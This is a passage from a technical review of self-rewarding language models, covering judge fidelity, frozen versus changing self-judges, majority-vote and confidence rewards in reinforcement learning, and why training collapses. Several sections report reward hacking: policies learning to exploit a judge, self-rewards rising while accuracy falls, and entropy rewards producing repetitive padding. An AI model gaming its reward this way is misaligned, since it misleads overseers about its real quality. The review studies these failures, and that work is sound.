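Checking whether successive models agree can't reveal a mistake they share. Zhu and colleagues tried both CREAM and the original self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.2-3B, using OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the answers were safe. The share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% with the original loop and to 56.4% with CREAM.

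Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two judges within one model instead: the prompted judge and the implicit reward. When they ran the original loop on Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in every round. That is a bad sign. If the judges pick the better answer with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they disagree with probability

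$$\tfrac12 \;-\; 2\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\big(b-\tfrac12\big)$$

This equals one half only if at least one judge is no better than a coin toss. Shared errors would make disagreement rarer, so they can't explain the result.

Zhou and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the two judges' predictions together when at least one of them is confident, and they use DPO only on pairs where both judges pick the same answer. The model relabels the pairs at every training step, so the labels come from the latest version of both judges. To make the prompted judge less sensitive to wording and order, they average its predictions over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

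The reported improvement in length-controlled win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0 is 14%. However, the method trains two judges to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they could make mistakes independently.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different reason why the loop stalls. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, so the chosen and rejected answers become more alike. In the paper's runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between their quality scores from GPT-4o mini shrank ninefold over the rounds. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients for the two answers, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair that is nearly identical.

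The method therefore takes the two answers in a pair from different stages of training. The starting model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14, often from the starting model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above its own best, that answer replaces the chosen one. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

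Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 56.3%, while the original loop reached 55.0%. On ARC-Challenge, their method raised it from 53.1% to 54.9%, while the original loop reached 53.8%. They ran their method for two rounds and the original loop for four, to allow for the extra training in each round of their method. The advantage on GSM8K is about 17 problems. The advantage in chat was much larger, with a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 compared with 19.7%. Most of that advantage came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1%.

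The current model remains the judge throughout, so this repair improves the contrast in the pairs but doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If the policy drifts towards a bad pattern that the judge scores highly, pairing new answers with old ones could speed up the drift. Wang and colleagues also note that the method works only if the original loop produces at least some improvement.

One study replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judge model whose parameters stayed fixed. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did better. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' model reached a win rate of 27.9% in the first round with the self-judge, but 24.6% with an outside reward model of 34 billion parameters. These tests change the quality of the judge as well as whether it is frozen. Separating the two effects requires a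 frozen copy of the initial self-judge.

### Measuring the judge on the model's current answers

Zhu and colleagues ran that comparison. They first needed a measure of how reliable a self-judge is on the answers it actually has to label. Self-reward fidelity (SRF) is the agreement between the model's own scores and those of an oracle, an outside judge that the experiment treats as correct. With $r_\theta$ for the model's score and $o$ for the oracle's, both between 0 and 1,

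$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,1-|\,o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)\,|\,\big]$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of the model's current answers on which the two verdicts match. It can therefore fall because the judge gets worse or because the model starts writing answers that are harder to judge.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to each question, judged whether each was safe, and was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. GPT-5 was the oracle, and answer quality is the share of answers it labeled safe.

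With unaltered self-labels, quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because at the start a judge that called every answer safe would have matched GPT-5 89.9% of the time, more often than the model's own judge did. Such a judge would be useless for training because it could never rank one answer above another.

To test the effect of worse labels, Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the verdicts that had agreed with GPT-5. Reversing 5% of them lowered the initial fidelity to 80.6%, and quality rose by 0.3 points over three rounds. At an initial fidelity of 76.3%, quality fell by 6.1 points, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3. When they instead corrected some wrong verdicts, quality rose to 95.6%. The same loop could therefore improve or damage the model, depending on how many of its labels were right.

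### What freezing the judge prevented

Wrong labels would hurt training with any judge, so these results alone don't show that the changing judge was at fault. As a control, Zhu and colleagues gave two runs the same first update, with the same answers and the same altered labels. One run then used the current model as its judge, and the other used a copy of the starting model. Both policies kept training on new answers, with no further changes to the labels.

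The table shows the change in answer quality in percentage points. The figures for the first update come from subtracting the later change from the total.

| Initial fidelity | First update, shared | Next two rounds, changing judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | – | −9.2 | −0.4 |
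| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the first two rows, the first update improved the policy even though some labels were wrong. This fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that random label errors mostly cancel out. The policy got worse later, when the changing judge was producing its own labels and no one was altering them. The altered labels apparently damaged the judge more than they damaged the answers.

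The frozen judge limited the loss of quality but did not reverse it. At an initial fidelity of 72.1%, quality stayed slightly below where it started, even though the frozen judge had the parameters of the original, undamaged model. In the last row, where 80% of the correct verdicts had been reversed, quality fell a little further even with the frozen judge. The pattern is not perfectly smooth, since quality fell less with the changing judge at 67.8% than at 72.1%.

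Zhu and colleagues also manipulated the training prompts, and again the damage kept growing with a changing judge but levelled off after the first round with a frozen one.

### Which judge did better with unaltered labels

With unaltered labels, answer quality after three rounds was slightly higher with the changing judge (92.2%) than with the frozen judge (about 91.5%). Zhu and colleagues caution that their figures don't establish statistical significance, so the 0.7-point difference may be chance. The frozen judge's fidelity, or agreement with GPT-5, stayed at 84.8% on the new answers, while the changing judge's rose to 91.1%, but this closer agreement brought little extra quality.

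Their own remedy is a compromise between the two. It takes 16 fixed question–answer pairs and finds the directions in which a change to the parameters would most directly alter the judge's verdicts on them. Each DPO update then loses part of its movement in those directions. With $\Delta$ for the update and the columns of $Q$ for the directions (at right angles to one another and of length 1), the model moves by

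$$\Delta-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training. When $\alpha$ is 1, the verdicts on the 16 pairs stay approximately fixed, but the rest of the model can still change. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

The remedy helped most with Llama-3.2-3B, the model whose quality had dropped from 88.6% to 45.4% without any tampering. With the remedy, it finished at 84.4%. Three stronger models that had trained well without the remedy finished 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with it.

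The removed parts of the updates, which are side effects of training on answers, also show why a changing judge may gain so little in ordinary training. In the third round on Llama-3.1-8B with unaltered labels, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts to work out how each part would have affected the judge's accuracy. Measured by squared size, 45% would have made the judge more accurate, 40% would have made it less accurate, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

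### Beyond the safety task

The comparison between changing and frozen judges covers only safety, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. GPT-5's verdicts were treated as correct, so any mistakes it made count as correct too. Safety is an easier starting point than hard mathematics, because about 90% of the answers were already good. The comparison ran for three rounds, which may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit a frozen judge. In experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, a policy learned to do this after about 100 updates.

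Zhu and colleagues ran the original loop on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but without a frozen judge. The table shows Qwen3-4B before training and after three rounds with unaltered labels.

| Qwen3-4B | Quality before | Quality after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.2% | 34.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
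| MMLU-Pro | 62.4% | 69.6% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

Models can therefore improve on reasoning tasks while their judge changes, although they might have improved as much with a frozen one. The Llama models did worse on MMLU-Pro, where their fidelity fell over the rounds even with ordinary prompts and labels. The ARC-Challenge scores need some caution, because Llama-3 scored about 80% on that test in *CREAM* before any self-rewarding. A score of 32% suggests that the two papers ran or marked the test very differently.

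The safe level of fidelity also depends on the model and the task. Qwen3-4B improved on ARC-Challenge with an initial fidelity of 78.5%, whereas Llama-3.2-3B stopped improving on the safety task at about 77% and Llama-3.1-8B got worse at 76.3%. Developers would therefore have to watch how fidelity changes during their own training runs.

Estimating fidelity takes relatively few outside labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, estimates from 256 labelled answers averaged within 0.1 points of the full measurement, with a standard deviation of about 1 to 2 points. Even 32 labels were enough to tell a healthy run from a badly damaged one, in which fidelity had fallen from 84.8% to 74.4%.

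## Majority votes and confidence as rewards in online reinforcement learning

In 2025, much of the work on self-rewards moved from rounds of DPO to online reinforcement learning. The rewards became simpler, usually a majority vote over final answers or a measure of the model's confidence. Early papers reported large gains from training without known answers. In longer runs on thousands of problems, however, accuracy rose and then fell while the self-reward kept increasing.

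### Groups of answers instead of pairs

Prasad and colleagues turned votes into preference pairs for DPO. Most of the newer methods instead use GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each of the $G$ answers to a problem into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

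Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and developers can add the same KL penalty as in RLHF.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the problem about the teacher who needs 60 pens in packs of 12, and five of them agree. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

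| Final answer | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 packs | 5 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 6 packs | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 3 packs | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

The right answer is 5, but the calculation would be the same if five of the answers had been 6. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this reward discards information, because the second most common answer gets the same reward of zero as an answer that appears only once.

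If all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO's total push towards the majority answer is strongest when the vote is evenly split and weakens as agreement grows. ScPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs whose winner won by a large margin.

DPO did not disappear from this work, since Wang and colleagues used an online version of it.

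### Voting on the test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) to train models on the test questions, without the correct answers, so that the models could adapt to the problems they had to solve. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, a program finds the most common one, and GRPO trains on 32 of the answers with the reward from the example above.

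The table shows accuracy before and after training, separately for each test. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
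| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |

These scores aren't comparable with those of models that have never trained on the test questions. But after training on one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the other tests. On MATH-500, training with majority votes as rewards came close to training with the known answers to the same questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on AIME even though its majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems at first. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly gets no reward because it differs from the majority answer, even though the majority is wrong too. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them, and 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

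The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model was right only about 13% of the time. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the majority answer is wrong, GRPO makes only wrong answers more likely. Lucky hits limit the damage on such problems but do not show the model the right answer.

### Confidence as the reward

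A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this requirement with Intuitor, a method that rewards the model's confidence while it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero if the model has no preference about what comes next, and rises as its preferences become stronger. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, it would be 0.43 if one token had a probability of 0.7 and the others shared the rest equally, and 2.08 if the favourite had 0.97.

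The score at each position doesn't depend on which token the model picks. A solution scores well if the model's next-token predictions are consistently confident. Intuitor uses this score in GRPO instead of a reward for correctness.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems from MATH, with seven answers per problem. LiveCodeBench tests programming and CRUXEval-O tests reasoning about code, neither of which was part of the training.

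| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding known answers. Intuitor scored 3.4 and 2.4 points lower than known answers on the two mathematics benchmarks, though Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as matching. On code, Intuitor did better than both other rewards. They suggest that rewarding the whole path of reasoning transfers better to new tasks than rewarding only the final answer. Intuitor also led the model to write much longer solutions, which may have helped with code.

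### Five self-rewards and how they failed

Different groups had tested these rewards on different models and for different lengths of time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of the rewards under similar conditions in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind doesn't use known answers. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

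At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or exceeded training with known answers. Then accuracy fell on all three tests, while the share of answers matching the majority kept rising. Someone watching only the self-reward would have thought training was going well. The other rewards also led to declines, but of different kinds.

| Self-reward | How it scores an answer | How training failed |
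|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the token probabilities from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Answers shrank |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive padding |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average spread of the probabilities at each token | Repetitive padding |

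A small example shows why rewarding probability shortens answers and the two entropy rewards lengthen them. If every token in a 20-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.12 and the average log-probability is −0.105. Suppose the model then adds 20 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, that leave the mathematics unchanged. The product falls to 0.10 because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. The average rises to −0.058 because the padding is easier to predict than the solution.

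Majority voting avoids both problems because it depends only on the final answer. Training with it didn't collapse within one pass through the data, but it did later. Even when He et al. combined the settings that had made training most stable, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes.

Training collapsed sooner with more votes. With 32 answers per problem, it collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. More answers make the vote less noisy, but they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates.

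He and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. Self-certainty did not collapse when they added the KL penalty. It also stayed stable with every number of answers per problem they tried, though it improved little. They did most of the tuning on a single small model.

### What sharpening leaves unexplained

He and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to sharpening, the process by which training makes a model's favoured answers more likely. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers to a problem agree with the majority. If training fully optimised the vote reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that share would become

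$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With beta at 1, a majority answer's share of 40% would grow to 64% after one round and 83% after two. An actual update moves the share only part of the way. The paper proves that if the majority answer never changes and its share rises with every update, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start.

The theorem explains why wrong answers become entrenched, but can't by itself explain why accuracy falls. If each problem kept its initial majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would move towards the starting model's majority-vote accuracy and stay there. Accuracy can fall below that level only if some correct majority answers become wrong, which the theorem assumes never happens.

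Experiments support the theorem when the model trains on a single problem and has nothing else to learn from. He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Two greedy answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong.

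But training on one problem also affects others. The researchers trained the model on each of six problems for which the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The test was favourable, because the answers to those two problems had already changed to right when the model trained on them directly. Still, the result shows that a bad label on one problem can accompany progress on another, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes.

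### Small sets of problems were safe

The number of training problems mattered a great deal. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, with majority voting and 600 updates per run. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. In three repeats, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

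Less training on the small sets doesn't explain this. Each update used 32 problems, so the model went through the smallest subset 600 times and the largest only about once. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO may also limit the change in a simpler way. On the smallest set, the model soon gave the same answer in nearly all its attempts at each problem, and GRPO gives answers no advantage when they are all the same.

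In one run, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, all the majority answers were still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen.

These results make test-time training the safest use of such rewards. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and scores on AIME 2024 also improved. TTRL's success may therefore be partly due to its small test sets, such as AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

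The timing of the collapse can help in choosing which model to train. He et al. recorded the update at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards were correct, which happens when nearly all of the model's answers match a wrong majority. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point also tended to gain more from ordinary training with known answers. The ordinary runs used 5.6 times as many tokens as the vote runs. He et al. present the measure as needing no known answers, but its formula checks the rewards against them.

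Larger models sometimes collapsed earlier than smaller ones. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 updates before the 3-billion-parameter version. Zuo and colleagues had found that TTRL produced larger gains in larger models, which they attributed to more accurate votes. These results can both be true, since TTRL's gains came from small test sets and the collapses came from long training on many problems.

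### A shared push towards one answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) proposed a reason why more problems make collapse more likely. All problems share the network's parameters, so an update on one can shift the answers to all the others. The shared shift might be towards a certain number, an answer format or shorter answers.

The theory uses a simplified model with $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model answers plus to problem $i$, and $p$ the corresponding probability. With three votes per problem, the average push on the log-odds is

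$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which favours whichever answer is already more likely. Each problem has a parameter of its own, and all share one further parameter, whose influence on every answer has strength $\lambda$. With $\eta$ for the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ for the average push over all problems, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows as $N$ grows because each problem supplies a smaller share of the updates. The second is the shared shift, which doesn't slow because every problem contributes to it.

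If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes cancel. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance, say towards plus. Problems leaning towards plus then push slightly harder and those leaning towards minus slightly less, so the imbalance grows. It grows only while the model is unsure, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%. Once most problems are outside this range, the imbalance shrinks.

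The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their separate answers before the imbalance becomes large enough to flip them. More problems take longer to settle. The critical number is approximately

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the initial log-odds of each problem's preferred answer, and $F^{*}$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

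In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial 62% preference for one answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the vote reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The language-model experiments came close to the threshold, but this means little because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely.

Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Given six digits, the network had to predict whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, then with majority-vote rewards alone, and counted a run as collapsed if one answer came to dominate the training problems.

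The key test removed the shared shift. In a modified version, the network also processed the input with its two halves swapped, and the program subtracted the second output from the first, so anything that moved both outputs equally cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding put a strong shared parameter back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. In the unmodified network, collapse became more common with more training problems, as in the language-model experiments.

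This is good evidence that a shared shift can cause collapse, but the theory predicted individual cases poorly. For 71% of the cases tested, a simulation based on measurements of the initial network correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The simulation did poorly partly because the coupling between problems changes during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and a two-way choice without a chain of thought is much simpler than solving AIME problems.

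### How much of the early gain came from the reward?

Much of the evidence for the early gains comes from Qwen models, some of which also improve when the reward is random or wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect, and Ding cites it as evidence that meaningless rewards can help some base models. If they can, a gain under majority voting doesn't prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the votes.

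Some of the improvement clearly comes from learning to present an answer. Before training with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K in a chat format because it produced repetitive text. Afterwards it scored 71.1%. Training on 7,500 competition problems without answers is unlikely to have taught it grade-school arithmetic.

TTRL's results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show a similar pattern. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. Training raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens. Much of the gain probably came from finishing solutions properly, because a model limited mainly by its mathematical ability should have done best on the easiest problems from the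 start.

For He and colleagues, the run with 32 wrong majorities is evidence that training on a small set is safe. But if the model improves when almost every label is wrong, correct labels can't be the source of the gain. A similar effect may account for part of the improvement in other runs.

The gains aren't confined to Qwen. TTRL raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average over the four tests by 8.2 points, compared with 23.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhao and colleagues also report improvements with Llama and OLMo models. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is an especially useful case because it had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so it should have had less to learn about format. TTRL raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%, but its accuracy on MATH-500 by only 1.3 points.

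Llama models were less stable than Qwen models over longer training. When He and colleagues trained on the full set of 17,000 problems, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning didn't collapse during the run, but a fine-tuned Llama model improved briefly and then collapsed.

Another reply is that TTRL does more than make a model repeat its favourite answers. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy with a single answer was 68.1%, while the original model reached only 50.8% by voting over 1,024 answers. A vote that large should filter out most random formatting failures, so better presentation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. (The paper labels this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.)

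None of these comparisons includes a run of the same model with random rewards, which would show how much of the gain depended on the votes. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments with self-written rubrics, random rewards did not improve the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, so even Qwen models don't always benefit from them.

### Attempts to make training stable

Some remedies are meant to improve the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an outside tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose its majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

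*Co-rewarding* (2026), by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, has the model answer both the original question and a reworded version. In the formula that He and colleagues give for it, an answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original question and another for matching the majority on the reworded one:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[y=\mathrm{maj}(x)\big]+\mathbf{1}\big[y=\mathrm{maj}(x')\big]$$

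Here $x'$ is the reworded question, maj is the majority answer, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose most answers to the pens problem are 6 packs, but most answers to a reworded version are 5. Both answers then get one point, so the reward no longer favours the mistaken 6. If both majorities were 5, that answer would get two points and 6 would get none.

Rewording should therefore help with mistakes caused by a particular phrasing. It won't help if the model makes the same mistake in both versions, because the wrong answer then earns both points. The same network answers both questions, so a shift towards one answer could affect both votes.

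Ding tried to counter the shared shift by adding a bonus for varying the answers across problems. In the digit task, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, while none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of at least 0.5 did. Accuracy still fell from 82% before training to about chance. The network now used both answers equally often, but it chose between them by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task, so the reward still didn't track correctness.

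He et al. had more success with self-verification, in which the model judges whether its own answer meets the conditions of the task. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression takes some search, but checking it is easy. Trained on 4,000 puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base both reached higher accuracy than with trajectory-level entropy. The share of correct verdicts dropped around update 200, as the models began to exploit the judge, but recovered and stayed above half while true accuracy kept rising.

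The model's ability to follow instructions affected the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% and rose to over 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the base version improved with only one. The paper classes self-verification as an external reward because checking a sum is easier than finding one. In these runs, though, the model being trained still judged its own answers, and a few lines of code could have checked each sum without error.

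## Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2: self-judgment tied to outside checks

Self-rewards with no outside check often improve a model for a while and then mislead it. In 2025, two Chinese companies used self-judgment in much larger systems and tied the judge to outside information. Kimi K2, a general assistant from Moonshot AI, ranks its own answers to open-ended requests and uses problems with checkable results to keep its judging up to date. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs, earns part of its reward for assessing its own proofs accurately. Both systems did very well on public tests, but neither developer reports a run without the self-judgment, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed. A smaller experiment on ordinary mathematics problems isolates the effect better.

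### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

The developers' technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. In mathematics, logic and coding, the rewards for reinforcement learning came from known answers and software tests. Other tasks have no such check. In its announcement of the model, Kimi gives the example of writing a research report. For these tasks the team used a "self-critique rubric reward", which works as follows:

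1. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on public and in-house preference data teaches K2 to judge answers.
2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as a critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
4. Training makes the better-ranked answers more likely.

K2 judges general conversation by three core rubrics: whether an answer is clear and relevant, whether it keeps the conversation flowing, and whether it stays objective without flattering the user. Two stricter rules forbid an answer from opening with praise ("Good question!") or explaining why it is good. Staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The developers can make a rubric mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own sense of a good answer.

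The update in step 4 isn't DPO, but it uses the same log-ratio. For each answer, training minimises

$$\Big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers to the same prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote them and $\tau$ plays the role of beta. The loss is zero when the implicit reward equals the amount by which the answer beat the average. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and two answers have rewards of 1 and 0. The loss then pushes the better answer towards being 2.7 times as likely as before and the worse one towards 0.37 times. Unlike DPO, this loss also uses the size of the difference between the rewards. The developers don't explain how they turn the critic's ranking into a number.

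### Checkable problems as practice for the critic

During training, K2 also keeps solving problems whose results can be checked, and the team uses those solutions to keep updating the critic. They don't describe this update in detail. Presumably the critic compares a right and a wrong solution to something like the pens problem, and training corrects it when it prefers the wrong one. The critic therefore keeps getting outside evidence about the model's latest answers, which a self-judge without these checks lacks.

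The K2 developers expect the critic's practice on checkable problems to improve its judging on tasks that no program can check. They may be partly right, since following an argument closely helps with both. But a critic could start scoring one style of poem higher without becoming less accurate in mathematics, and the checkable problems would not reveal the change. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating feedback quality separately from the model's ability. The K2 team compares the finished model with its competitors but gives no accuracy figures for the critic.

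The Kimi K2 report acknowledges that its rubrics penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single, decisive answer, so K2 may sound more certain than it should. Keeping the critic accurate on mathematics wouldn't correct this bias, because it comes from the rubrics.

K2's results are consistent with its critic being useful, but they don't establish that it was. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where language models judge the answers, K2 scored 85.0%, and the next best model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 72.8%. That lead could come from the self-critique reward, pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, fine-tuning or other changes to the training. The judges may also favor the confident style that the rubrics encourage. Human voters rated K2 highly too, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard after more than 3,000 blind votes.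 Its 69.6% on AIME 2024 isn't evidence for self-judgment, because the rewards for mathematics came from known answers.

### A verifier for proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare, so the check that K2 relied on in mathematics isn't available. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to mark proofs. Their system has three roles:

| Role | What it does | What it earns a reward for |
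|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 | Matching the expert's score, with flaws that are real |
| Meta-verifier | Scores the verifier's analysis | Matching the expert's score for that analysis |
| Prover | Writes a proof and then assesses it | A high score from the verifier, and an accurate self-assessment |

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier receives a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

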